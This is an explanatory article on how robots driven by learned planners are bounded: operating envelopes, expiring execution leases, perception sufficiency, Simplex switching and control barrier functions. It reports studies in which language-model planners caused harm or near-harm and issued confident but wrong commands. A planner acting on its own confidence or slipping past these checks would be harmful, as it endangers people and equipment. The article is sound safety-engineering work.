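# Operating envelopes, execution leases and perception sufficiency in robots and embodied AI

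## Proposing an action and being allowed to perform it

Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a body, such as a robot arm, a vehicle or a humanoid. In many of these machines, a learned model now takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, then outputs a movement or a request for one. Some of these outputs are mistaken and could injure someone or break equipment, so engineers place limits between the model and the motors. An operating envelope is the stated set of conditions, states and actions within which a robot may operate. An execution lease permits actions within a stated scope and expires at a deadline unless it is renewed. Perception sufficiency means that the available sensing evidence is good enough to justify a particular action.

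*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the founder of the company STATE16, gives the simple example of a mobile robot in a warehouse aisle. The robot is told to move to a target pallet, and its model proposes driving briefly at 1.2 m/s, a little under walking pace. The robot takes 0.25 s to react to what it senses, its brakes slow it at 1.6 m/s², and its designers want it to stop with 0.2 m to spare. It has an estimate of its position, an estimate of the clear distance ahead with some uncertainty, and a map of allowed and restricted zones.

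### The layers of a robot

The planner is the model that proposes the driving. It may be a language model or a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The harness is the software around the planner that passes it observations, checks its proposals and sends approved commands to the executor. The executor is the software close to the motors that carries out those commands and can reject or stop them. Motor control then turns each command into wheel speeds or joint torques. These roles are defined by function, and a single program may fill more than one. In a large system, a language model often does the planning and calls a VLA as one skill among several.

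The harness can make a large difference to how well a model performs on robot tasks. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) collected published results for one language model, GPT-6 Astra, on the same 42 robot tasks. Success rates ranged from 22% to 85%, depending on the harness and the test protocol.

The layers run at very different rates. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* puts motor control at roughly 50 to 1,000 updates a second and learned control skills at about 5 to 200. A large general-purpose model used as the planner has no fixed rate and may take several seconds to tens of seconds per decision. GPT-6 Astra took 7.7 s per decision in one simulated navigation test and 18.56 s per call in another test, where it issued robot actions directly. Multiplying each interval by the warehouse robot's speed gives the distance the robot would roll before the next decision or correction.

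| Layer | Time per update or decision | Distance covered at 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Motor control | 1 to 20 ms | 1 mm to 2.4 cm |
| Learned control skills | 5 to 200 ms | 6 mm to 24 cm |
| GPT-6 Astra, navigation test | 7.7 s | 9.2 m |
| GPT-6 Astra, issuing actions directly | 18.56 s | 22 m |

Designers accept such a slow planner because, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a model small enough to keep up with the control loop plans poorly. One common compromise pairs a vision-language model of one to seven billion parameters, running 7 to 10 times a second, with a much smaller network that acts 120 to 200 times a second. Larger models are slower still, but they bring broad knowledge to tasks the robot wasn't trained for. Planners could become faster, but robots will still need a fast layer underneath because some events leave no time for deliberation. People correct their grip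 about 74 ms after an object begins to slip, and a robot carrying a glass vial must react about as quickly.

In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how much the delay can increase collisions. They had eight vision-language models steer a robot through simulated city streets among pedestrians and vehicles, once with the simulation frozen while the model decided and once with it running. In the most crowded setting, collisions rose from 3.31 to 40.68 per run, a factor of 12.3. Most of the increase came from contacts that happened while the model was still deciding. Collisions during the robot's own movements roughly doubled, from 3.31 to 6.38, and this smaller increase better reflects the danger of acting on outdated observations. The instructions to the models also differed between the two conditions, so timing may not explain the whole gap. The models chose every move, so the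 result applies to a slow planner with no fast layer beneath it to brake or step aside.

When Xu and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort above the default, total collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per run because of the extra waiting, although collisions during movement fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9.

### Proposal and authorisation

A planner's output is only a proposal. Authorisation is the separate decision about whether the proposed action may be carried out now. In Or's formulation, the planner is a probability distribution π(a | o, g) over actions a, given the observations so far o and the goal g. Authorisation is a function G(a, s, C, e) of the proposed action a, the estimated state of the world s, the active constraints C, and run-time evidence e, such as sensor health, uncertainty estimates and alarms. It has five possible results: authorise, modify, block, switch to a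 fallback, or escalate to a person.

Or's central claim is that a high value of π does not imply that G returns "authorise". In the notation, the planner's inputs include neither the constraints nor the evidence about the sensors. A designer can narrow the gap by writing the site's rules into the planner's instructions, so that it tends to propose actions that follow them, but a separate check is still necessary for when it does not.

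In software, this distinction depends on which component has the power to move the robot. *CRAFT* (2026), a harness for robot agents, gives each power to exactly one component. Planners may propose actions but cannot send physical commands. Only a supervisor dispatches commands and controls deadlines and cancellation, while the robot's native control software issues the motor commands and controls the local stop. A learned proposal cannot relax a site rule, and a successful run does not lift a prohibition.

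*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to robots run by commercial language models: the planner "holds no standing permission to act on the robot". In its tests, six models caused harm, or came close to it, in between 9% and 77% of runs. The checks in *LEASH* are also learned models, which score each proposal from camera images. A planner and a checker that look at the same misleading image can make the same mistake, so separating the authority to act from the planner is easier than building a check that is independent of it.

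The form of a proposal also affects what a check can examine. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* describes a tradeoff between legibility and the amount of information a planner passes down. A text command is easy to read but carries little information about position and none about contact or timing. A picture of the desired scene adds the layout. A latent embedding, a list of numbers internal to the network, carries the most information but is opaque. A harness can compare "drive to the pallet at 1.2 m/s" with a speed limit and a map, but it can't do this with an embedding. A robot whose planner passes down embeddings therefore needs the check lower down, at the executor, where speed and position are explicit again.

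### Why confidence is not evidence of safety

Many planners produce a measure of their own confidence, and it would be convenient to use that measure in place of authorisation. Some VLAs build each movement from a few discrete symbols, or tokens, and assign a probability to every candidate token. Averaging the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) examined whether such scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that the robot succeeds in 80% of the trials in which it reports 80% confidence. They point out that training ties the token probabilities to the model's next action and only indirectly to the outcome of the task, so any link between the probabilities and the outcome needs testing. They found miscalibration in simulated trials and proposed methods to reduce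 it.

A VLA's confidence can be a poor guide to its success, so a robot can miss its grasp and go on issuing confident commands. In a small experiment reported in *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) ran OpenVLA, an openly available VLA from 2024, on ten simulated manipulation tasks, each from ten different starting states. It succeeded in 58 of the 100 runs. He measured how well low confidence identified the failures using the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. The unmodified model scored 0.4485, slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance.

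Further training on successful and failed runs made the model's confidence more informative. The same summary of that confidence reached 0.7327, although average task success fell from 58% to 55%. A simple linear readout of the original model's internal activity reached 0.6436 without changing the robot's behaviour. These results come from one model in one simulator, and Godwin did not test whether an alarm built on the score would prevent any accident. They do suggest that, with suitable training, a model's low confidence could be a reasonable ground for refusing an action.

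Even with perfect calibration, high confidence would be a poor reason to allow an action, because the score only estimates success at the task. Across all the real-time runs at default settings in *RT-Safe*, the models reached their destination 94.4% of the time, but did so without a collision, hazard or traffic violation only 0.7% of the time. A perfectly calibrated planner could have reported 94% confidence of arriving even though almost every journey included a safety event. The score also doesn't reflect errors in sensing. If the warehouse robot's map is out of date, for example, the planner computes both its route and its confidence from that map. When a robot acts on such faulty information while everything appears to be working, Or calls it a silent failure.

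### Three questions for the robot in the aisle

Suppose, then, that the planner proposes driving towards the pallet at 1.2 m/s and is highly confident.

The operating envelope determines whether a proposed action is within bounds. The robot's speed must be below the limit for the aisle, its route must stay out of restricted zones, and engineers must have tested its brakes for the load. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) observes that a label such as "indoor operation" is too vague for this check because it leaves out payload, human proximity and other variables that directly affect risk.

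*Is permission still current?* The harness may have approved the drive when the aisle was free, and the wireless link may have failed a moment later. In ten seconds the robot covers 12 m on an approval that nobody can withdraw. An execution lease limits that distance by making the approval expire. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes a design in which the executor grants authority until a deadline on its own clock, and new output from the planner cannot extend it. If the harness crashes, it stops renewing the lease and the authority runs out.

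Whether perception is sufficient depends on both the evidence and the proposed action, so no camera or map is sufficient in general. In Or's example, something blocks part of the view and reduces the clear distance the robot can rely on to 0.8 m, while stopping from 1.2 m/s takes 0.95 m. The speed is within the permitted limit and the lease may have seconds left, but the sensing does not justify this movement, though it might well justify a slower one.

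When an action is refused on any of these grounds, or permission ends, the robot's fallback behaviour takes over. The safe state is a condition of the machine in which the risk is acceptable. This often means standing still, but not always. A wheeled base can usually brake and wait, but a gripper holding a load may have to keep squeezing.

### Where the names come from

In engineering, an "envelope" is the range of conditions within which a machine can work properly, as in an aircraft's flight envelope. Automated driving has a similar term, the operational design domain (ODD), for the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. An ODD mostly describes surroundings such as roads, weather and light. A robot's operating envelope also includes the robot's own state and the actions it may perform.

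"Lease" comes from distributed computing, where one computer grants another the use of a resource for a limited time, so that a holder that crashes cannot keep it forever. *RegenHarness* (2026) uses the word in a similar sense, for a reservation of a resource such as a robot's mobile base, with an owner and an expiry time. The paper warns that a lease is not an emergency stop. *Physical AI* also requires the executor to begin its fallback by the time the lease expires. This difference matters when reading a robot's specification, because the expiry of a reservation lets another program claim the base but does not stop the wheels, which requires a separate mechanism.

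The term "sufficiency" comes more loosely from the theory of decisions and sensing. Statisticians call a summary of data sufficient when it keeps all the information in the data about the quantity of interest. A related idea in decision problems is to stop gathering evidence once more of it would not improve the choice. *When to Make a Decision* (2026) applies this idea to a mobile robot with an arm that has to collect every mug in an unfamiliar room. If the robot starts too soon, it may miss mugs it has not yet seen, so it must work out when its knowledge is sufficient for the task and, until then, move its base, head or hand to look further.

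The terminology is not yet standard. *Physical AI* uses the term "command leases", *When to Make a Decision* refers to "task-sufficient" perception, and Or discusses evidence that is sufficient for "physical commitment".

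## The operating envelope: what it contains and how it is written down

Engineers can define an operating envelope as a set. Let s be the state of the robot, a the action it proposes and c the condition of its surroundings. The envelope E contains every combination (s, a, c) in which the robot may act. For the warehouse robot, s includes its speed, position and load, a might be "drive towards the pallet at 1.2 m/s", and c includes the floor, the light and the distance to the nearest person. Nobody could list all these combinations, so engineers write n conditions, each either true or false, and the envelope contains the combinations that meet all of them:

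E = {(s, a, c) : g₁(s, a, c) and g₂(s, a, c) and … and gₙ(s, a, c)}

A single condition may depend on all three parts. A speed of 1.2 m/s may be acceptable with an empty platform in a clear aisle, but not with a heavy load or beside a person. Separate ranges for speed, load and distance can't express this. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) call the parameters and their ranges the taxonomy of an ODD, and the relations between parameters its ontology. A car's minimum turning radius, for example, depends on its speed. Such relations can be almost impossible to work out in advance, though the ranges are often obvious.

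The definition also needs a rule for values that engineers do not understand well. *The Law of Task-Achieving Body Motion* (2026) defines the scope of a robot's guarantees by the tasks, environments, robot models and physics model, and by the physical parameter intervals in which that physics model can be trusted. When an estimated parameter falls outside its interval, the framework abstains. An envelope needs a similar default, so that the robot treats a combination of values as outside the envelope unless there are grounds to place it inside.

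### Three scales

The word "envelope" can refer to bounds at three scales. The design envelope covers everything the manufacturer built the machine to handle, and in automated driving its nearest equivalent is the ODD. The task envelope sets narrower bounds for one job at one site. The instantaneous envelope contains what is acceptable at this moment, given what is around the robot. Each should lie within the wider one:

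E_now ⊆ E_task ⊆ E_design

Suppose the manufacturer designed the warehouse robot for speeds up to 2.0 m/s, and the site's engineer allows 1.5 m/s for pallet trips in this aisle. A worker then leaves a trolley in plain view, 0.8 m ahead of the robot. The robot can stop in that distance, with its usual margin, only if it is travelling at about 1.0 m/s or less. The planner's proposed speed of 1.2 m/s is within the design and task envelopes but outside the instantaneous one. Once the worker removes the trolley, the limit rises, but not above 1.5 m/s.

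Driving engineers also have terms for the surroundings themselves, which are easy to confuse with these bounds. The International Organization for Standardization defines them in ISO 34503, its standard for describing ODDs (ISO, 2023). The "target operational domain" is the set of conditions a vehicle can expect where it will work, and the "current operational domain" is the set of conditions around it now. Both include conditions the vehicle can't handle. If a warehouse hoses down its floor every Friday, wet concrete belongs to the target domain even if the robot's envelope excludes it. The site must then park the robot on Fridays or buy one that can work on wet floors.

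### Fences, prohibitions and capability claims

A workspace fence limits only where the robot may be. Inside the fence, the robot could still drive too fast or carry more than its brakes can handle.

A list of forbidden actions allows anything it doesn't mention, whereas an envelope blocks anything that nobody has approved. Suppose a pallet sticks and the planner proposes to push it free with the robot's body. If nobody thought about pushing beforehand, the list allows it and the envelope blocks it. However, an envelope also blocks harmless actions that nobody foresaw, and a site whose robot refuses too often may be tempted to widen the envelope without doing the tests.

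A capability claim describes what a machine can do, which may differ from what it is allowed to do. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in Thea, a harness in which a language model calls a robot's skills as tools. An "embodiment profile" describes the robot's body, cameras and physical limits to the model, while a separate safety component restricts what the agent may do.

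Capability claims can also be too generous. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) points out that an arm may not be able to work everywhere it can reach, because the task may require a particular hand orientation or leave a joint close to its limit. An envelope based on reach alone would therefore include places where the arm works poorly.

### From driving to handling objects

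ISO 34503 sorts driving conditions into three groups. Scenery covers fixed features such as zones, lanes, junctions and road surfaces. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements cover other road users and the vehicle itself. Engineers then write statements that include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only in combination with another.

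The standard also calls for objective boundaries, so "rainfall below 2.5 mm an hour" is better than "light rain", which people can interpret differently. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) raises the same concern about "fuzzy" boundaries in adapting the ODD to farm machines. It also describes OpenODD, a format that both people and software can read.

These driving categories suit a machine that should avoid touching anything, but a robot that handles objects has to touch them, and the danger depends on what it holds and how. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a July 2026 survey that also proposes a framework for deploying robots, lists what the boundary should specify, including the robot's configuration, tools, payloads, object classes, workspace, kinds of contact, closeness to people, communications, task types and supervision.

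Details such as payload matter because a loaded robot can need more room to stop than a test with an empty platform would show. The warehouse robot needs 0.95 m to stop from 1.2 m/s, including its margin. If a load increases its total mass by half and its brakes supply the same force, its deceleration falls from 1.6 to about 1.07 m/s² and its braking distance grows from 0.45 to 0.675 m. It then needs about 1.18 m in all.

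The framework applies the same reasoning to grippers, so a successful test with one gripper does not establish support for using another. The same closing command can hold a carton firmly with soft fingers and crush it with hard ones. Knowledge of what a carton is may carry over between robots, but contact forces, braking and safety thresholds depend on the machine. Under the framework, engineers analyse the effect of each change, run targeted tests for minor ones, and repeat the evaluation only when the robot's body or core behaviour changes.

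The envelope also determines how far a claim of safety extends. The framework grades these claims from T0, where no claim is substantiated, to T5, where the operator can keep a claim valid as the robot and its uses change. One example of T3 is a warehouse robot that picks and places objects within validated workspaces, payloads and object classes. Using a more capable model does not by itself raise the grade. The scale has no numerical thresholds and is not a certification, so each industry would have to set its own limits.

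Before an action begins, the framework requires a check called runtime admission. It covers the task, the robot's configuration and health, the surroundings, permissions, whether a fallback is available, and whether the evidence behind the action is valid. For example, an action that engineers tested in an empty workspace might be allowed near a person, but only at reduced speed. Any of these conditions can change, so the robot must keep checking them while it acts.

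### A written envelope for the warehouse robot

Suppose the warehouse robot also has an arm that lifts cartons onto its platform. A short task envelope might look like the example below, though its limits are illustrative and a real site would derive them from its own tests and risk assessment.

| Condition | Measurable variable | Limit | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Wheel speed | 1.5 m/s, or 0.5 m/s with a person within 2 m | Wheel sensors and a camera-based person detector |
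| Position | Distance to the nearest restricted zone | At least 0.3 m after allowing for position error | Position estimate compared with the current site map |
| Room to stop | Clear distance ahead | At least the stopping distance, including 0.2 m to spare | Laser scanner, at every control update |
| Payload | Mass on the platform | 80 kg, the heaviest load in the tests | Load sensor after each pick-up |
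| Object class | Product code | Closed cartons on the approved list | Barcode scan before each pick-up |
| Gripper | Tool identifier | The model used in the tests | Electronic reading at start-up and after a tool change |
| Contact | Gripping force | 60 N, and no pushing with the body | Force sensor and a check of the proposed action |
| Floor | Slope and surface water | Slope up to 2%, no standing water | Tilt sensor and an inspection by staff each shift |
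| Supervision | Trained operators on duty | At least one | Operator log-in |

The check on surface water is the weakest in the table. A pipe could burst an hour after the inspection, and the robot would keep driving as if the floor were dry. The site could add a moisture sensor, or always limit the robot to a speed that is safe on a wet floor and accept slower trips all year. Writing down a check for every line reveals such gaps before the robot starts work.

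Choosing the level of detail is also difficult. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, give the example of an office robot whose description mentions "doors". Some sensors cannot detect a translucent door, so the description must also specify the material. A shuttle bus in a pedestrian area may need separate entries for children and adults. But each distinction multiplies the cases to analyse, and ten variables with five values each produce almost 10 million combinations. Hawkins and colleagues therefore recommend revising the description as engineers learn which differences affect safety.

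### The argument from testing

A written envelope lets engineers argue from a limited number of tests to safe use:

1. Tests and analysis show that the robot is safe inside the envelope.
2. In use, the robot stays inside the envelope.
3. The envelope names every condition that matters to safety.
4. Therefore, the robot is safe in use.

The third premise is needed because testers can try only a sample of the combinations in the envelope. If the envelope did not mention water, every test might be run on a dry floor. A robot on a wet floor would then meet all the written conditions even though nobody had shown that it could stop there.

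Tests provide limited evidence even when the list of conditions is complete. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) treats listing every driving situation as impossible and instead calls for test cases that cover all the essential ones. If a robot completes 1,000 independent runs without an accident, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its accident rate is below about 0.3% per run. At 200 trips a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean an accident roughly every two days. The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real ones. Engineers therefore need other evidence, such as calculated stopping distances and tests designed to find difficult cases. ISO 34503 calls for scenarios both inside and outside the ODD, to check that the system isn't used where it shouldn't be.

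A site also cannot guarantee that the robot will always stay inside its envelope. A person can step into the aisle, and a software update can take the robot outside its tested configuration even if the aisle hasn't changed. ISO 34503 specifies how to describe an ODD and calls for fallback manoeuvres when a vehicle leaves it, but does not cover how to monitor the ODD. Hawkins and colleagues account for such exits by splitting the safety case into two arguments, one that the system is safe within its operating context and one that it remains sufficiently safe outside it. This makes the second premise more realistic, because the robot can leave the envelope as long as it recognises the boundary early enough to respond safely.

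The claim that the envelope names everything that matters is the hardest to defend. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to show that they have included every element that could affect safe operation, even those unrelated to the robot's task, but acknowledge that nobody can list every scenario in a complex, open setting such as an urban street. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adds that engineers often choose machine learning precisely because they can't specify the domain fully. It is therefore hardest to show that an envelope is complete in the kinds of setting where learned models are most useful.

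### Do human descriptions capture what matters to a learned model?

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that adding missing items to a list of operating conditions may not be enough, because the differences that affect a neural network's output may not match any category in a human description. Engineers can build a motor for a certain temperature range and use a simple sensor to detect when it leaves that range. A human operator understands the surroundings in roughly the way the designers do, whereas a neural network processes arrays of numbers. People expect fog to be difficult, for example, but the network may struggle with something nobody would think to mention.

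One of their examples is an image recognition model that labelled street art on a building as a bus. Another is the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an automated driving system repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost information about the pedestrian's path. Ryan and McDermid expect that more detailed descriptions and more training data would only "plug a few more holes" and might create false confidence.

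Engineers would still begin with a human description when designing the model. They would then probe the trained model to find where it actually works, compare the result with the description, and look for ways to manage the gaps. They would retrain the model only when a gap was dangerous enough and had no better remedy. Each round of training could change where the model works, so they would have to repeat at least part of the process. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible this is.

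One reply is to draw the boundary from data. Christensen and colleagues represent each recorded operating condition as a point xᵢ, with one coordinate for each parameter. A new condition x receives a score between 0 and 1 for its closeness to each recorded point:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

The matrix Σᵢ controls how quickly the score falls with distance along each coordinate. The method then combines the scores:

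α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

If only two recorded points are close enough to matter, with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition counts as inside the envelope if the combined score reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold by deciding what share of valid new conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, assuming these come from the same source as the recordings.

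Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of a preliminary aircraft collision avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres, whose true domains they knew. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the true domain. However, with the threshold set for 10% mistaken exclusions, it recognised only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. The test covered large areas that were missing from the recordings. A robot with such an envelope would rarely act outside its true domain but would refuse much legitimate work.

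The method can also exclude gaps within the data. In a separate test, the researchers excluded one region of the vertical system's domain. The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the recorded points, wrongly accepted 54.7% of the test points from that region. Their method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when it was given examples of what to exclude.

This method improves how boundaries are drawn, but it resolves only part of the objection. As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, it finds where data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. If drivers habitually take a blind corner too fast, that speed ends up inside the boundary. People also still choose the coordinates, so if nobody recorded water on the floor, data about speed and payload will not produce a boundary for it.

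Another reply is to monitor the model's inputs as well as the written conditions. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) separately requires that inputs fall within the ODD and that they match the data used in development. New reflective wrapping on the pallets might satisfy every line of the warehouse envelope and yet produce images unlike any in the training data. A monitor could detect this even if nobody had anticipated reflective wrapping. Monitoring reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because an unusual image may be harmless and a familiar-looking one can still mislead the model.

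Engineers can also make the envelope depend less on learned perception. In the warehouse table, the wheel and load sensors do not depend on how the network interprets an image. The lower speed limit near people is more vulnerable because it relies on a camera-based detector. The site could instead slow the robot for any object within 2 m, person or not, though each trip would take somewhat longer. Ryan and McDermid's objection is therefore most serious for conditions that only a learned model can check. A home robot has many more of these than a warehouse robot.

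### Water over a laptop

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers an arm that carries a cup of water over a laptop. The arm touches nothing along the way and stays within its workspace, speed and payload limits, but a spill could ruin the laptop. The same path would be acceptable if the arm were carrying a dry sponge.

An envelope can forbid a robot to carry an open container of liquid above electronic equipment if its variables include what the robot is holding and what is beneath that object. Speed and payload limits alone can't express this rule, because the danger depends on where the container is relative to the equipment. A map of obstacles wouldn't show the area to avoid either, because the space above the equipment is empty.

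The exception can itself have an exception, such as when a shelf between the cup and the laptop would catch much of a spill. Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026) consider this case in *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*. Their method reduces the estimated risk by comparing the straight-line distance to the laptop with the shortest route through free space. If the cup is 0.3 m above the laptop but the route around the shelf is 0.9 m long, the method multiplies the severity of the hazard by about one third before other adjustments. The motion planner weighs the resulting cost against other costs, which discourages a risky path without forbidding it. To use this cost in an envelope, engineers would have to choose a level of risk at which the robot must refuse.

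Defining an envelope gives engineers a place to write such conditions but does not help them think of every one. Brunke and colleagues use a language model to propose conditions for each pair of objects. For a cup of water and a laptop, the model marks "above the laptop" as an unsafe position for the cup, calls for caution near the laptop and restricts the cup's rotation. A safety filter then enforces these constraints, changing unsafe commands only as much as needed. This saves people from writing thousands of rules by hand, but the envelope will omit any hazard the model fails to identify.

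The warehouse can handle this more simply because its list of approved objects contains only closed cartons, and a barcode scan can enforce that without any judgement about laptops. A household robot that has to serve drinks can't exclude open cups, so its envelope must depend on recognising both the liquid and whatever the liquid might damage.

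## Keeping a moving robot inside its envelope

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sets of states, using the example of a car travelling at 160 km/h, 0.6 m from a wall. The car is in the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule at that moment, because it has not hit anything yet. It is about to crash, so it is outside the safe set, which contains only the states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules. A moving robot has to stay in the safe set, so checking only whether it is breaking a rule now is not enough. For the warehouse robot, the two sets differ by the distance it needs to react and brake.

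### Room to stop

Suppose the robot is travelling at speed v when it comes upon a trolley standing in the aisle. During its reaction time τ it keeps its speed and covers a distance vτ. Its brakes then slow it at a constant rate a, so it stops after a further v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, which gives a braking distance of v/2 × v/a, or v²/(2a). Adding a margin m gives the stopping distance:

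d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m

With Or's figures of 1.2 m/s, 0.25 s, 1.6 m/s² and 0.2 m, this comes to:

d = 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 m

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 2.0 m/s, the manufacturer's limit in the earlier example, the robot would need 0.50 + 1.25 + 0.20 = 1.95 m, about twice as much. Solving the equation for v gives the highest speed at which the robot can still stop within a clear distance D:

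v_max = −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2a(D − m))

For the trolley 0.8 m away, this gives the earlier limit of about 1.0 m/s.

The reaction time must include sensing, computing, passing messages and waiting for the next check. A check that runs 20 times a second can add 0.05 s, or 6 cm at this speed, so the check belongs in the fast layer below the planner. The formula also assumes that the obstacle stays still. A person walking towards the robot shortens the clear distance, and the separation formula in robot standards accounts for this movement.

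### Switching to a trusted controller

In the Simplex architecture, a monitor uses a check of this kind to switch the robot between two controllers. The high-performance controller (in the warehouse, the planner and its learned skills) does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. The safe controller, such as a routine that brakes in a straight line, is simple enough for engineers to analyse. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed the design as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. Simplex is one form of runtime assurance, which covers any mechanism that checks an unproven controller's commands during operation and overrides them when necessary.

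Suppose the monitor runs every 0.05 s, the robot is moving at 1.2 m/s, and the aisle ahead is clear for 1.00 m. The robot needs 0.95 m to stop, so it is still safe. But if the planner keeps control until the next check, only 0.94 m will be left. The monitor therefore has to evaluate the state that the next command would produce and switch to the braking routine now.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) identifies this switching rule as the main difficulty in designing a Simplex system. The rule has to switch early enough to prevent an accident, but switching too early loses much of the better controller's performance.

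A similar arrangement saved a pilot in May 2016. Hobbs and colleagues recount that a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

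The pilot was the unproven controller in that aircraft, and the system could work without detecting why he had stopped flying. A robot's monitor can likewise be independent of how the planner works, so engineers can install a new planner without repeating the safety proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for learned controllers for this reason. Simplex limits what the learned controller may do, which is much easier than verifying the controller.

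Engineers must also decide when the planner gets control back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the safe controller in the traditional design never gives control back, so the warehouse robot would stay parked after someone had moved the trolley. Their version can switch back, and it also retrains the neural controller after unsafe commands. If it switches back too readily, a robot near the boundary may alternate between braking and driving.

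### Computing where the robot can end up

The stopping formula is simple because the robot brakes in a straight line. An arm with seven joints or a drone among moving obstacles has no equally simple formula. Reachability analysis handles such machines by computing which states a system can reach from a given state within a given time, using the commands available to it.

Before the robot is switched on, engineers can look for its viability kernel, the largest set of states from which some available sequence of commands keeps the robot within its constraints forever. Hobbs and colleagues derive the kernel exactly for a vehicle approaching a wall. In the warehouse robot's symbols, it contains the states where D ≥ v²/(2a), and v²/(2a) is the braking term of the stopping distance.

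For more complicated machines, a common method divides the states into a grid, which quickly becomes too large as variables are added. With 100 values per variable, four variables give 100 million points, and the twelve that describe a drone give 10²⁴. Approximate methods need less computation, but they often find a safe set much smaller than the true one, so a robot that uses it will stop when it doesn't need to.

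The alternative is to test one state at a time while the robot operates. The computer predicts where the proposed command would take the robot and then simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, from there. Let φ(t; x) be the state after t seconds of that manoeuvre starting from x. If A is the constraint set and B is a smaller set already known to be safe, such as standing still in free space, the states that pass form the set:

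S = {x : φ(t; x) ∈ A for all t from 0 to T, and φ(T; x) ∈ B}

The second condition prevents the simulation from ending just before a crash. An aeroplane cannot stand still, so its B may consist of safe circling paths. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the proof that the backup controller is safe. In one case study, neural networks prevent collisions among groups of F-16s even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands.

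A single simulated path assumes exact values for deceleration and reaction time. If the warehouse robot's deceleration may be anywhere from 1.4 to 1.8 m/s² and its reaction time anywhere from 0.20 to 0.30 s, a cautious calculation uses the worst values, 1.4 m/s² and 0.30 s. The stopping distance becomes 0.36 + 0.51 + 0.20 = 1.07 m, so 1.00 m of clear aisle is no longer enough. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that the prediction can become less accurate as the simulated path gets longer.

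### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the planner's command entirely. A safety filter changes it only as much as the constraints require, and many filters do this with a control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter allows only commands that satisfy the condition:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

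The left side is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive number that engineers choose. h can fall quickly far from the boundary, where it is large, but only slowly near the boundary, and it cannot fall at all once it gets there. h is a control barrier function only if the robot has at least one command that satisfies this condition in every safe state.

The stopping distance provides such a function for the warehouse robot:

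h = D − vτ − v²/(2a) − m

Let u be the commanded acceleration, with negative values for braking. The clear distance shrinks at the robot's speed, and the speed changes at rate u, so:

dh/dt = −v − (τ + v/a)u

Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives the highest acceleration the filter allows:

u ≤ (γh − v)/(τ + v/a)

At the boundary, where h = 0, the robot must brake at v/(τ + v/a). This is always less than a, so the robot can brake that hard.

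The reaction and braking terms are essential. If h were only the clear distance minus the margin, its rate of change would be −v, and the acceleration would not appear in the condition. The filter could not act on the command until the robot was already too close.

Suppose the aisle is clear for 1.15 m, so that h = 0.20 m, and the engineers have set γ to 2 per second. The planner commands zero acceleration to hold the robot at 1.2 m/s. At this speed τ + v/a is exactly 1 s, so the highest acceleration allowed is 2 × 0.20 − 1.2 = −0.8 m/s². The filter replaces the planner's command with −0.8 m/s², the closest permitted value, and after 0.05 s the robot has slowed to 1.16 m/s. If the planner had commanded braking harder than 0.8 m/s², the filter would have passed the command unchanged.

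The table shows what the filter does to the same request at other distances, assuming the robot is still moving at 1.2 m/s when it reaches each one.

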